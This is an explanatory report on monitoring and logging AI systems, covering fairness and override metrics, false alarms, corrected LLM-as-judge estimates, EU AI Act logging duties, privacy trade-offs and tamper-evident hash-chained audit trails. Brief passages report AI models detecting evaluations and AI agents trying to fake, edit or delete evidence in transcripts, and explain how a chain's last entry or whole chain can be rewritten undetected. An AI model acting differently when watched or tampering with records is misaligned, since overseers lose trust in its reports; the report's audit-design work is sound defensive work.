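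The record must also name the kind of error, since the dispute over the COMPAS tool arose from two defensible definitions of fairness. The plan's limit of 0.80 for the ratio between groups' recommendation rates follows the American four-fifths rule, which Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a case where regulation provides a testable definition. If the tool recommends 27% of women and 36% of men, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the limit and requires action. The ratio can be calculated without ground truth, but for that reason it cannot show whether the tool passed over qualified women.

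Override rates measure how often people depart from the tool's recommendation. Suppose that in October recruiters turned down 620 of the 6,888 applicants whom the tool recommended and invited 66 of the 13,100 whom it did not. That is 686 overrides in 19,988 decisions, or 3.4%, which is within the plan's limits of 2% and 20%. But the rate is 9% for applicants the tool recommended and 0.5% for the rest. Recruiters seem to check the people the tool recommends and hardly look at the others, so the employer should record both rates.

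Even then, a low rate could mean either that the tool is right or that recruiters have stopped thinking. One way to tell which is to insert a few made-up applications with plainly wrong recommendations and count how many the recruiters correct.

Complaint counts need a denominator, such as the number of applicants, and a note on how people could complain. If the employer moves the complaint form to a less visible page, the count will fall even if the tool has not improved. Small counts also vary by chance. If complaints average four a month, about one month in 20 will have eight or more with no change in the tool.

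### False alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. If a company tests 20 independent measures every week, it should expect an average of one false alarm a week (20 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one in a given week is 64%. After a year of this, staff will probably ignore real alarms too.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 measures is then tested at the 0.25% level, so at most 5% of weeks bring a false alarm. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive to real changes. Singh reports both fewer false alarms and lower sensitivity for drift detectors, but the detailed results list identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction, so the experiment is poor evidence of how much it helps.

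Control charts, which factories have used for about a century, set limits from a measure's own normal variation, usually three standard deviations either side of its average. For an error rate that averages 3% in samples of 400, one standard deviation is √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400), or 0.85 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 5.6%. A measure that follows a bell curve falls outside such limits about 0.27% of the time. Twenty such measures, checked weekly, would produce one false alarm roughly every 18 weeks instead of every week. But these limits would usually miss a rise from 3% to 4%. A cumulative chart catches more of these small changes by adding up the deviations from week to week.

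Even a single measure, if tested weekly at the 5% level, has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats them as a form of betting. A gambler starts with €1 and repeatedly bets against the claim that the error rate is within its limit, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. If the alarm is set to go off at €20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

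*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applied such a test to models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early, using data on 1.3 million loans. Many teams would track such a model by its monthly AUC, a measure of how well it ranks loans. Xu used the real loans and the real number of early repayments in each month to simulate how the AUC would have moved if the relation between scores and early repayment had never changed. For a model retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUC between 2004 and 2015, though the uncertainty is large (57% to 100%). Most of the monthly variation in AUC may therefore have had nothing to do with the model getting worse.

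From 2016 onwards, Xu's sequential test for a loss of predictive strength raised no alarm for either the retrained model or the unchanged one. A separate measure of the overall repayment level crossed its limit for both models in January 2018. A bank with these results would adjust the predicted level before considering a new model. Another rule, which tests for any change in predictive strength, signalled a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018, but it guarantees only that the time to a false alarm is at least 20 months on average. A record should therefore state what each test guarantees.

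### When a language model does the grading

Human review is slow, so many companies have a language model grade the outputs of another AI system. The grader makes mistakes of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs that it leaves alone. If the company knows both, it can correct the result:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

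Suppose a grader reads all of the roughly 20,000 reasons from October and flags 8% as misstating the CV. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. Of every 10,000 reasons, about 353 are wrong, and the grader catches 318 of them. It also flags 482 of the 9,647 correct ones, or 5%. About six in ten flags are therefore mistaken, even with this high sensitivity and specificity.

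The employer has to estimate the two rates by comparing the grader's verdicts with human ones, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the employer tested its grader on 100 bad and 400 good reasons, the formula gives a range of about 0.7% to 5.8%. Running the grader on millions more outputs would hardly narrow the range, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the test on the 400 good reasons. The recruiters' direct review of 400 cases gave a narrower range, 1.7% to 5.2%, with less human work.

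The same happens with real data. Lee and colleagues compared seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. None was accurate enough to do better than direct review with the same human effort, though one was on an easier benchmark. In 10,000 simulated repetitions per setting, their corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did. These results strongly support correction when a grader is used, but whether a grader is worth using depends on the task.

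A grader is more economical if the company can reuse estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity each month. Lee and colleagues show that reuse works if the grader's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the case where verdicts also depend on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler, who works at the job site Indeed, had two graders mark two language models' answers to exam questions in mathematics and biology.

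The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, so a value near 0 is a warning sign. In biology, one grader reached 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A comparison that assumed the grader was equally accurate on both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The CV vendor should therefore test its grader again whenever it changes the underlying language model, which is also when it most wants to compare results from before and after the change.

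A sequential test can also combine human and machine verdicts. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a few true answers to correct many machine-made ones, and they prove a limit on false alarms that holds however poor the machine's answers are. In one experiment, they monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions. Each step supplied one question with a true answer and 15 without.

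The model's average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a test using only the true answers. A stronger grader brought the alarm forward to about step 450. The gain is modest, and the default setting allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many companies would find too high. Rao and colleagues still list the right balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

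### Measures that people learn to beat

Goodhart's law applies to almost every measure above. Recruiters who know that an override rate below 2% triggers interviews can overrule the tool in a few harmless cases each month to stay above that threshold. A vendor can tune its tool to the 300 reference CVs in the plan so that their scores never change. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a warning, because the cars' software recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Similarly, Rao and colleagues note that some AI models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

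A common reply is to rotate the measures and keep some unannounced. The employer could replace a third of the reference CVs each quarter, draw review samples on random dates, and mix test applications with real ones so that neither the tool nor the recruiters can recognise them.

Choosing measures in secret seems to conflict with the requirement that criteria be fixed beforehand, because the company could pick flattering measures after seeing the results. It can prevent this by fixing the whole pool of measures and the method of random selection in advance, and depositing both with someone outside the monitored team. Rotating the test CVs also makes trends harder to read, since a change in the score may reflect the new CVs. Keeping two thirds of the set each quarter lets the company compare scores on the CVs that both quarters share.

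None of this helps if the measure captures the wrong thing. A tool that scores every reference CV consistently can still be unfair. Measures are harder to game when they are paired so that gaming one worsens the other. For example, a vendor could reduce the number of overlooked candidates by recommending everybody, but recruiters would then reject a much larger share of the recommended applicants.

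### The fields of a measurement record

The record of a measurement should contain the raw counts as well as the percentage. An auditor can calculate any interval from 12 errors in 400 cases, but "3%" might also come from three errors in 100 cases, which give an interval of 1.0% to 8.5%. The following invented entries record the check of the tool's reasons.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure and formula | Reasons that misstate the CV ÷ reasons reviewed; written definition of "misstate", version 2 |
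| System and period | Tool version 4.2; 1–31 October 2026 |
| Cases covered | 19,988 scored applications; 12 unreadable files left out |
| Sample | 400 at random, equal chance of selection; script and random seed on file |
| Baseline | None; a drift measure would need the baseline period, bands, shares and rule for empty bands |
| Source of truth | Two recruiters working separately; a third settled nine disagreements |
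| Counts | 12 errors, 388 correct, none missing |
| Result and method | 3.0%; 95% Wilson interval 1.7% to 5.2% |
| AI grader | 8% flagged; 3.5% after correction (0.7% to 5.8%); sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, from 100 bad and 400 good reasons written by version 4.2; grader's version and instructions on file |
| Threshold | None; trial measure outside version 3 of the plan |
| Other tests | Seven planned measures in the same month, results on file |
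| Calculation | P. Lindqvist, 6 November; J. Novak repeated it from the stored verdicts on 9 November |

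## What the system logs, for how long, and with what privacy limits

Most monitoring measures start from log entries, and nobody can recover what was not logged. The provider therefore has to decide before release what the tool will record, without knowing what questions people will ask later.

### Choosing the events

*AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), a draft logging standard from the European standards committee CEN, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, such as a change in a sensor reading, prediction accuracy, security status or the quality of stored data. An expected change that fails to happen also counts. In the invented CV case, that could be a nightly batch of applications that never arrives. Software that writes an entry only when it receives a file would miss this, so the vendor needs a scheduled check that records the missing batch.

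A system goes through more changes than are worth recording. Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard on AI logging (ISO/IEC 24970), the provider decides, based on risk, which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones it should log.

Suppose the vendor's risk assessment includes the risk that the tool loses part of a CV when converting it to text and so gives a qualified person a low score. The tool can detect this by comparing the number of pages in the file with the number it converted. A difference is relevant unless the missing page was blank. The vendor might still log both page counts for every application, because calculating how often pages go missing also requires the normal cases.

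Under the ISO/IEC draft, the technical documentation must justify these criteria, the privacy limits and the accuracy of the timestamps. It must also specify how the system handles failures such as running out of log memory. An auditor should read that part closely, since a tool that keeps scoring after its log fills up produces decisions with no record. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Whenever the vendor adds a row to the monitoring plan, it should therefore check that the log contains the data for that row.

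### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. aai-institute's *Record keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

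The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. For these systems, the log must show at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which inputs led to a match and who verified the result. An investigator could use this minimum to study people the system matched wrongly, but not people it missed. The CV vendor would have the same gap in its records if it logged only the applicants the tool recommended.

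Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can override this. The European Commission's *Article 26* has the wording for deployers.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The list of amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) does not include Articles 12, 19 or 26. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, also shows no changes to their text. The date they start to apply did change, and for hiring tools it is now 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

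Who controls a log depends largely on who hosts the system. If the CV tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably controls the technical log, while the employer controls the record of the recruiters' decisions. If the employer runs the tool itself, it may hold both. Where relevant, the vendor's instructions must describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the vendor must give it access to any logs the vendor controls.

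Neither retention duty covers a log held only by the supplier of the underlying language model. Article 25(4), as amended, partly remedies this by requiring the vendor and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The vendor should use this agreement to obtain the supplier's log entries, or at least to learn how long the supplier keeps them.

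The Act's retention periods are poorly matched. Under Article 18, the vendor must keep its technical documentation, including the monitoring plan, for ten years after the system goes on the market. If it keeps logs for only six months, it could show an inspector in 2029 what it had planned to record in October 2026, but none of the entries from that month. Six months may also be too short for hiring disputes, because the entries about an October decision may already be gone when a rejected applicant's lawyer writes in May.

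Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires. Springlex's *Article 12 Logging* (2024) reproduces an EU rule requiring financial firms to specify the events they log, the retention period and the security measures. The rule is meant to address intrusions and misuse of data. A bank that designed its logs only for this purpose might record every login but not which model version scored a loan application.

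### What the draft European standard adds

For the purposes of Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct a sufficient account of how a system functioned from its automatic logs. The account must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a narrower aim than explaining a decision. A log could prove that version 4.2 ran as sold throughout October without showing why one applicant scored 41.

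The draft groups events by the purpose they serve. The examples below are invented, and the first row combines two groups.

| Purpose of the events | Example in the CV case |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations | The tool converted three of a CV's four pages |
| Indicating a possible substantial modification | The underlying language model changed |
| Post-market monitoring | Score, recommendation and version for each application |
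| Helping the deployer monitor operation | The tool returned no score |

If any hazardous situation that the provider has identified could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep the logs until it is possible to identify the harm and attribute it.

CEN counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even if the person is unaware of it. A discriminatory rejection is arguably irreversible, since somebody else gets the job, and it may stay hidden for years. Read strictly, the rule could require hiring logs to be kept far beyond six months, with no obvious end. The vendor could set a defensible limit based on its own checks. If it compares results across customers once a year, it should keep the October entries at least through the next comparison and any investigation that follows. The rule covers only situations the provider has identified, so a careless risk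 assessment leads to shorter retention.

### The general model in ISO/IEC 24970

According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international draft standard supplies the technical specification, and the European draft connects it to the AI Act. Neither draft was final at the time.

In the ISO/IEC draft, a log entry can include a timestamp, the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the recorded data and a severity level. Entries result from ordinary operation (such as a user request), automated monitoring (such as a drift alarm) or human oversight (such as an override). An annex provides a sample data structure. The draft also counts notes added by hand as log entries, whereas Article 12 covers only automatic recording.

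According to *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, the draft requires error logs to capture the failed operation, any retries or fallbacks, and the steps to recovery. Recording retries is especially important in the CV case because scores can vary between runs. A log that kept only the last attempt might not show that somebody had rerun an application until the score suited them.

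### One decision of the CV tool

Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted recruitment into five stages. The system extracts information from the CV, converts it into numbers that it can compare with the job description, scores the applicant and produces a shortlist. Recruiters then make the final decision. An error at any stage can affect the later ones, so logging only the score is not enough. The invented record below combines the tool's log with the employer's applicant database.

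| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Application 07413; trace 7f3a | Which entries belong together? |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:31:07.412, UTC+2 | What happened first? |
| Input | Digital fingerprint of the CV file; job advertisement 118, version 2 | Is this the CV that the tool read? |
| Conversion | Converter 2.1; four pages in the file, three converted | Did the tool lose any text? |
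| Model | Tool 4.2; supplier's model name, dated version and settings | Which product produced the score? |
| Instructions | Version 17 of the vendor's instructions to the model | Had the vendor changed the criteria? |
| Output | Score 41; not recommended; one-sentence reason, in full | What did the tool tell the recruiter? |
| Errors | One timeout and one retry; supplier's request numbers for both | Was there an earlier score? |
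| Human decision | P. Lindqvist opened the score and reason, but not the CV, and rejected the applicant on 15 October at 16:20 | Did a person check the recommendation? |

This record shows that the tool failed to read the fourth page. The vendor can search for every other application in which the page counts differ, and the employer can reread those CVs. The record also shows that the recruiter could not have noticed the missing page.

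Logging the model's dated version matters because suppliers often offer a general model name that always points to their latest release. If only that name is recorded, a change of model does not appear in the log.

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle here. At 50 kilobytes per application, including the text, 20,000 applications a month would fill one gigabyte. Choosing what to log is harder for systems that process video or continuous sensor data. ISO/IEC also warns that logging can slow an AI system down.

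### One run of an agent

An AI agent chooses its own steps, so the provider cannot list them all in advance, and the log needs an entry for each one. Suppose the employer adds an agent that invites applicants to interviews. It can read the company's interview policy, look up calendars and send emails, but a recruiter must approve each email. All times in this invented run on 3 November are in UTC, one hour behind local time.

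| Time | Step | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Start | Request from J. Novak; agent version 1.3; model version; instructions, version 8; list of permitted tools |
| 09:14:04 | Retrieved document | Interview policy, version 5, with the passage that the agent received |
| 09:14:07 | Tool call | Calendar search for 10 November; result: free at 08:30 UTC |
| 09:14:12 | Model output | Draft email that offers 08:30 local time |
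| 09:16:40 | Approval | J. Novak; exact text on the screen |
| 09:16:41 | Tool call | Email sent; message number from the mail gateway |
| 09:16:42 | Outcome | Run complete; one invitation sent |

The agent invited the applicant an hour early because it treated a UTC time as local time. If the log omitted the calendar's original response, an investigator would see the wrong time in the email but could not tell whether the calendar or the model had caused the error. The retrieved passage also matters because the company may have rewritten its policy by the time anyone investigates.

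The approval entry must include the exact text of the email because "approved by J. Novak" could refer to an earlier draft. Novak approved the email about two and a half minutes after the draft was written, but the log cannot show whether she read it first.

### Why logs from several suppliers are hard to join

A trace identifier is a code that the system assigns to a run at the start and attaches to every log entry from that run. The entry for each step usually also includes the step's own code and the code of the step that caused it, so an investigator can rebuild the sequence even when several steps ran at once. The ISO/IEC draft requires links between entries where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

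This works well within one company. In the CV case, however, the employer, the vendor and the supplier of the language model each hold log entries for a single decision. The supplier may ignore the vendor's trace identifier and assign its own request number. If the vendor does not store that number, the two logs can be matched only by time.

Matching by time is unreliable. If the tool scores a night's 600 applications in ten minutes, or one per second, and the supplier's clock could be up to three seconds fast or slow, each application could match any of seven entries in the supplier's log. Retries add entries, and a missing time zone can shift a whole log by hours. The ISO/IEC draft therefore recommends a standard format for timestamps and a way to determine the time zone.

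The supplier may also delete its entries earlier than the vendor does. Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps in information along the supply chain can keep a provider from collecting evidence of compliance and make it harder for the deployer to oversee the system. The vendor can rely less on the supplier by recording everything it sends to and receives from it, but it still won't know what happened inside the supplier's service, such as whether a filter altered the request.

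### What privacy protections cost an investigator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process only the personal data that a stated purpose requires, and limits how long it may keep that data in a form that identifies people. A log of job applications contains names, career histories and sometimes health information. The duty to keep logs does not permit an employer to keep all of this indefinitely.

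**Minimisation** means recording only what a known purpose requires. For example, the log can refer to the CV in the applicant database instead of holding a second copy. The drawback is that the log may lack the data needed to answer a question nobody foresaw. If the vendor leaves out postcodes, it cannot later test whether the tool marks down people from poor districts. The vendor's documentation should therefore list the data it chose not to record.

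**Redaction** removes or masks details before storage, so the stored record differs from the input the model processed. If a name in a CV influenced its score, an investigator who reads "[NAME]" cannot see the cause, and running the redacted CV through the tool again may produce a different score. Automatic redaction can also delete the hidden instructions that an investigator is looking for. Consistent placeholders help somewhat because they show when two passages mention the same person.

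**Hashing** replaces text with a short digital fingerprint. If the applicant later produces a CV, the employer can check whether it is exactly the file that the tool read. But nobody can reconstruct the CV from the hash, and a change of one character produces a completely different result. If every copy of the file is gone, the hash says nothing about its contents. (Hashes can also link log entries together to expose later changes, which is a separate use.)

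Hashing protects short, predictable data poorly. There are only a billion possible nine-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds to find a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this. But if the vendor and the supplier use different keys, the same applicant gets two unrelated codes, and the logs become even harder to join. A hashed identifier is generally still personal data for an organisation that can link it back to the person.

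**Separate access tiers** preserve the most evidence. The employer's analyst might see scores and versions, while only a named investigator can open the CVs, and only with a second person's approval. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft lets the organisation's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete logs. Outsiders need permission and must guarantee that they will store the data securely and delete it once they no longer need it.

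However, the full data still exist, so thieves can steal them and managers can block access to them. The head of recruitment should therefore not be the person who grants access. Purpose limits can also be too strict. A Swiss rule quoted by the country's data protection authority, FDPIC, requires organisations to store certain logs separately for at least a year and use them only for data protection and security reviews. A company that applied the same limit to its AI logs probably could not use them to investigate unfair scores.

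When an organisation grants a deletion request, it removes that person's case from the record. The GDPR lets the organisation refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to hiring tools, employers can cite it when refusing to delete log entries they must keep. The argument is weaker for the full text of a CV, because the Act does not clearly require the log to contain it.

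Deleting CVs can also distort the result when an auditor repeats an earlier check. In the invented October sample, 14 of 200 applicants met every requirement, or 7%. If five of those 14 later had their CVs deleted, an auditor who reread the remaining 195 would find nine, or 4.6%, and might conclude that the tool had stayed within the 5% limit. The employer should keep the original counts and the reviewers' verdicts without names, and record how many CVs it later deletes from the sample.

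The rules for bias checks are stricter. The amended AI Act allows both providers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may not pass the data to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The employer therefore cannot simply send individual survey answers to the vendor. A later auditor will have to work from the counts for each group, so they cannot check whether the employer put people in the right groups.

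### A retention schedule

The invented employer and vendor agree on separate retention periods for different kinds of data, because a single period would either destroy useful technical data too early or keep CVs too long. They extend these periods for any case under complaint or investigation.

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical entries under an application number, without CV text | 24 months | Covers two yearly comparisons across customers |
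| CVs, full outputs and the list linking numbers to names | 12 months | Allows time for complaints and second readings |
| Survey answers on ethnic origin | Until the quarterly check and any correction are complete, at most 12 months | Sensitive data |
| Results of checks, with counts but no names | 10 years | Matches the period for technical documentation |

During the second year, an investigator could still count how often version 4.2 lost a page, but could no longer read the missing pages.

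A company can have a retention schedule and not follow it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs. The employer could test this each quarter by choosing an application from 11 months ago and asking a colleague who did not set up the system to produce its complete record. The same colleague could then check that a CV from 13 months ago has been deleted.

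## Protecting the record against alteration and omission

An auditor usually has to rely on records held by the company being audited. In the invented CV case, suppose the tool gave an applicant a score of 72 in October 2026, but the recruiter rejected her, and her lawyer asks for the record a year later. A score of 52 would make the rejection look more reasonable. The vendor's database administrator could change the number in seconds, and the altered entry would look like any other.

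AI agents may also tamper with records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts, and a few demonstrations of faked tool calls succeeded.

It is hard to stop people from altering data on machines they control. The more realistic aim is a tamper-evident record, in which others can detect later changes.

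### A hash chain worked by hand

A hash, the digital fingerprint that shows whether a CV file has changed, can protect a whole log if each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash that the system stores with record i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Many systems use SHA-256, which is too laborious to calculate by hand, so this example uses a simpler function. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new record's score, and keeps the last two digits, with h(0) = 10.

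| Record | Score | Calculation | Hash | Hash if record 2 had a score of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 7 × 10 + 41 = 111 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 72 | 7 × 11 + 72 = 149 | 49 | 29 |
| 3 | 55 | 7 × 49 + 55 = 398 | 98 | 58 |
| 4 | 60 | 7 × 98 + 60 = 746 | 46 | 66 |

If the administrator changes only the score in record 2, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 29 but finds 49 in the log. If the administrator also replaces 49 with 29, the mismatch moves to record 3, where the auditor gets 58 but finds 98. To hide the edit, the administrator has to recalculate every hash from record 2 to the end.

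The toy function has only 100 possible results, so a forger could easily find another record with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

### What a hash chain cannot detect

If the administrator deletes record 4, the last one, the other three hashes are still correct. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted a record at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 agent actions. The chain alone revealed the change at nine positions. It missed changes to the last record because there was no later record to expose them.

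An administrator with full access can also rewrite the whole chain. In the example, replacing the last three hashes with 29, 58 and 66 makes every calculation work. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports a test in which a hash chain exposed all 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings. But Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recalculate the hashes after altering the record. At the speed Nakrani measured for recording 100,000 events, a forger could rebuild a chain of that length in about four seconds.

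Finally, an event that never reached the log leaves no gap in the chain.

### Hashes that somebody else holds

To expose deleted endings and rewritten chains, the company can give the latest hash to someone outside its control. If the vendor sends the employer the number 46 on the evening of the fourth record, a chain that later ends in 66, or stops at 98, will not match. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) likewise describes a hash-linked log as tamper-evident only relative to a trusted copy of its latest hash.

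An outside copy of the log's hash protects only the records made before the copy. If the vendor sends a hash every night, it can still rewrite each day's entries until that night's hash is sent. In the *Agent Authenticator* (2026) design, every signed request from an agent carries the current hash, so each service the agent contacts holds a recent copy.

Who holds the record's fingerprint also matters. In the invented October check, the employer gave it to internal audit. That guards against a recruiter who edits the file, but a rejected applicant may not trust the employer's own auditors.

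**Signatures** show who approved a record. The writer signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. An administrator without the secret key cannot forge an entry, but a vendor that controls the key can sign a rewritten chain. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, acknowledges this limit and requires auditors to get the public key from an outside source, because otherwise a forger could deliver a false log with a matching key.

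**Timestamps** show that data existed by a certain time. A timestamp authority receives a hash of the records, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the records themselves. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) plans to use the EU's qualified timestamps, which are attractive to companies that expect litigation because they carry a legal presumption of integrity.

Even with timestamps, a company can have two versions of its log stamped on the same day and later present the more flattering one. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their system against such forks, in which two versions share a beginning and then diverge. Because each version was internally consistent, the system detected none of the ten forks without an outside reference. It detected all ten after the researchers had published hashes of the original on a blockchain.

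### Proving one record among a million

To connect record 2 with the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every later record as well. A Merkle tree avoids this. The system hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash, called the root, remains. With a, b, c and d as the hashes of four records:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that record 2 belongs to the log, the vendor supplies the record and two hashes, a and H(c, d). The auditor calculates b from the record, then H(a, b), then the root, and compares it with the root that an outsider holds.

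The proof that a record is in the log grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a million records it needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured a proof of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, in a log of 10,000 entries. Because the proof contains only hashes, a lawyer could check her client's record without seeing anyone else's. A related proof shows that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's.

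These structures can conflict with deletion duties. If a record in the chain contains a CV, removing the CV changes the record and breaks the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore store only a hash of the content in the chain, keep the content itself elsewhere, and encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand gets only the keys to those three. To make content permanently unreadable, the company must also destroy the higher-level key from which it derived the individual ones.

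The vendor in the invented case deletes even its technical entries after 24 months. It should keep the hash of the last deleted entry as the starting value for checking the remaining entries.

### An audit trail for decisions as well as events

In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed a three-layer architecture for an audit trail that records technical events and human decisions in one hash chain.

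In the capture layer, small software components called emitters report events from the tools a company already uses. These events include the end of an evaluation, a new deployment or a change to a prompt template. People add three kinds of decisions. An approval permits an action, such as releasing a model version. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, somebody vouches that a statement is true, for example that the company has a licence for its training data.

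The store layer adds all of this to a log that accepts only new entries. In the use layer, auditors recalculate the chain, filter the events for one model or deployment, compare versions and export evidence. The system can also log each export, so that later readers know who has seen what.

All events share the same core fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the event | Event number, time, type |
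| Show where it came from | System, person or component responsible |
| Connect it with other events | Model, dataset and deployment numbers |
| Describe it | Free-form details |
| Protect it | Previous hash, current hash, optional signature |

An industry can add its own rules to these fields. For instance, a profile for high-risk systems might require an approval before any deployment. Software could then search the trail for deployments that lack one.

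Ojewale and colleagues built a prototype in Python. One component plugs into a common tool for training models and records the settings and results of each run. Another runs in a web service and records hashes of requests and responses, the response time and, optionally, a short preview of the text. Staff enter their decisions through a command-line program. Everything goes into a text file with one event per line, and a checking function reports the position of the first mismatch.

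In the example of the imagined bank and its mortgage chatbot, investigators could filter the trail by deployment to find the test results at the time of approval, the customer groups that had access, the settings in force on the day, and any waivers. The bank would no longer have to reconstruct these facts from memory.

The trail would not show what caused the bad advice. If someone changed the prompt template two days before the conversation, the bank could run the customer's question through both versions several times and compare the answers.

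In the second scenario, patients at a hospital group missed follow-up care after doctors used an AI tool to draft their notes. The trail would show which version of the tool each unit used and whether doctors had to review the drafts.

Both scenarios are thought experiments. Ojewale and colleagues showed that the software works, but they did not test it in a bank, hospital or other organisation, leaving field studies to future work. It is therefore unknown whether busy staff would record their waivers honestly or whether investigators would find answers faster.

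They also go too far in writing that auditors can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has cut the trail short. Bindschaedler and colleagues' test shows that a chain alone does not reveal a missing last entry. The architecture allows for outside timestamps, which would help, but the prototype does not include them.

### What protection costs, and what happens in a crash

The hashing itself adds little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Most of their test events were synthetic, but the system also added only microseconds per event when they replayed five real runs of a coding agent.

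Waiting until a record is safely on disk takes the most time. Beshane's system gives whoever requests a decision a signed receipt showing whether the record has been saved there. On one computer, the system handled about 27,000 decisions a second when it temporarily kept new records in memory, and about 242 when it waited for the disk. The typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. This hardly matters for the CV tool, since even the slower mode could record a month's 20,000 applications in under a minute and a half.

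A company whose system gives a decision before the record is on disk can lose records in a crash without noticing. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may carry out an action and withholds each decision until its record is on disk. Shaw ran the service five times with each of 13 kinds of fault, including database crashes, network failures and a full disk, and five times without a fault. A separate program compared the service's answers with its records. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client had its record.

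Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed records before writing them to disk. In five crashes, the system lost seven decisions that clients had already received, losing at least one each time. Every chain still passed verification because the lost records were the newest.

The opposite error was more common. In the main test, the service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after a two-second deadline, when the client software would normally have stopped waiting. An entry permitting an action therefore does not prove the action took place. In a separate test, 65 actions left both a decision record and a notice that they had run without a decision, so adding the two kinds of entry together would count those actions twice.

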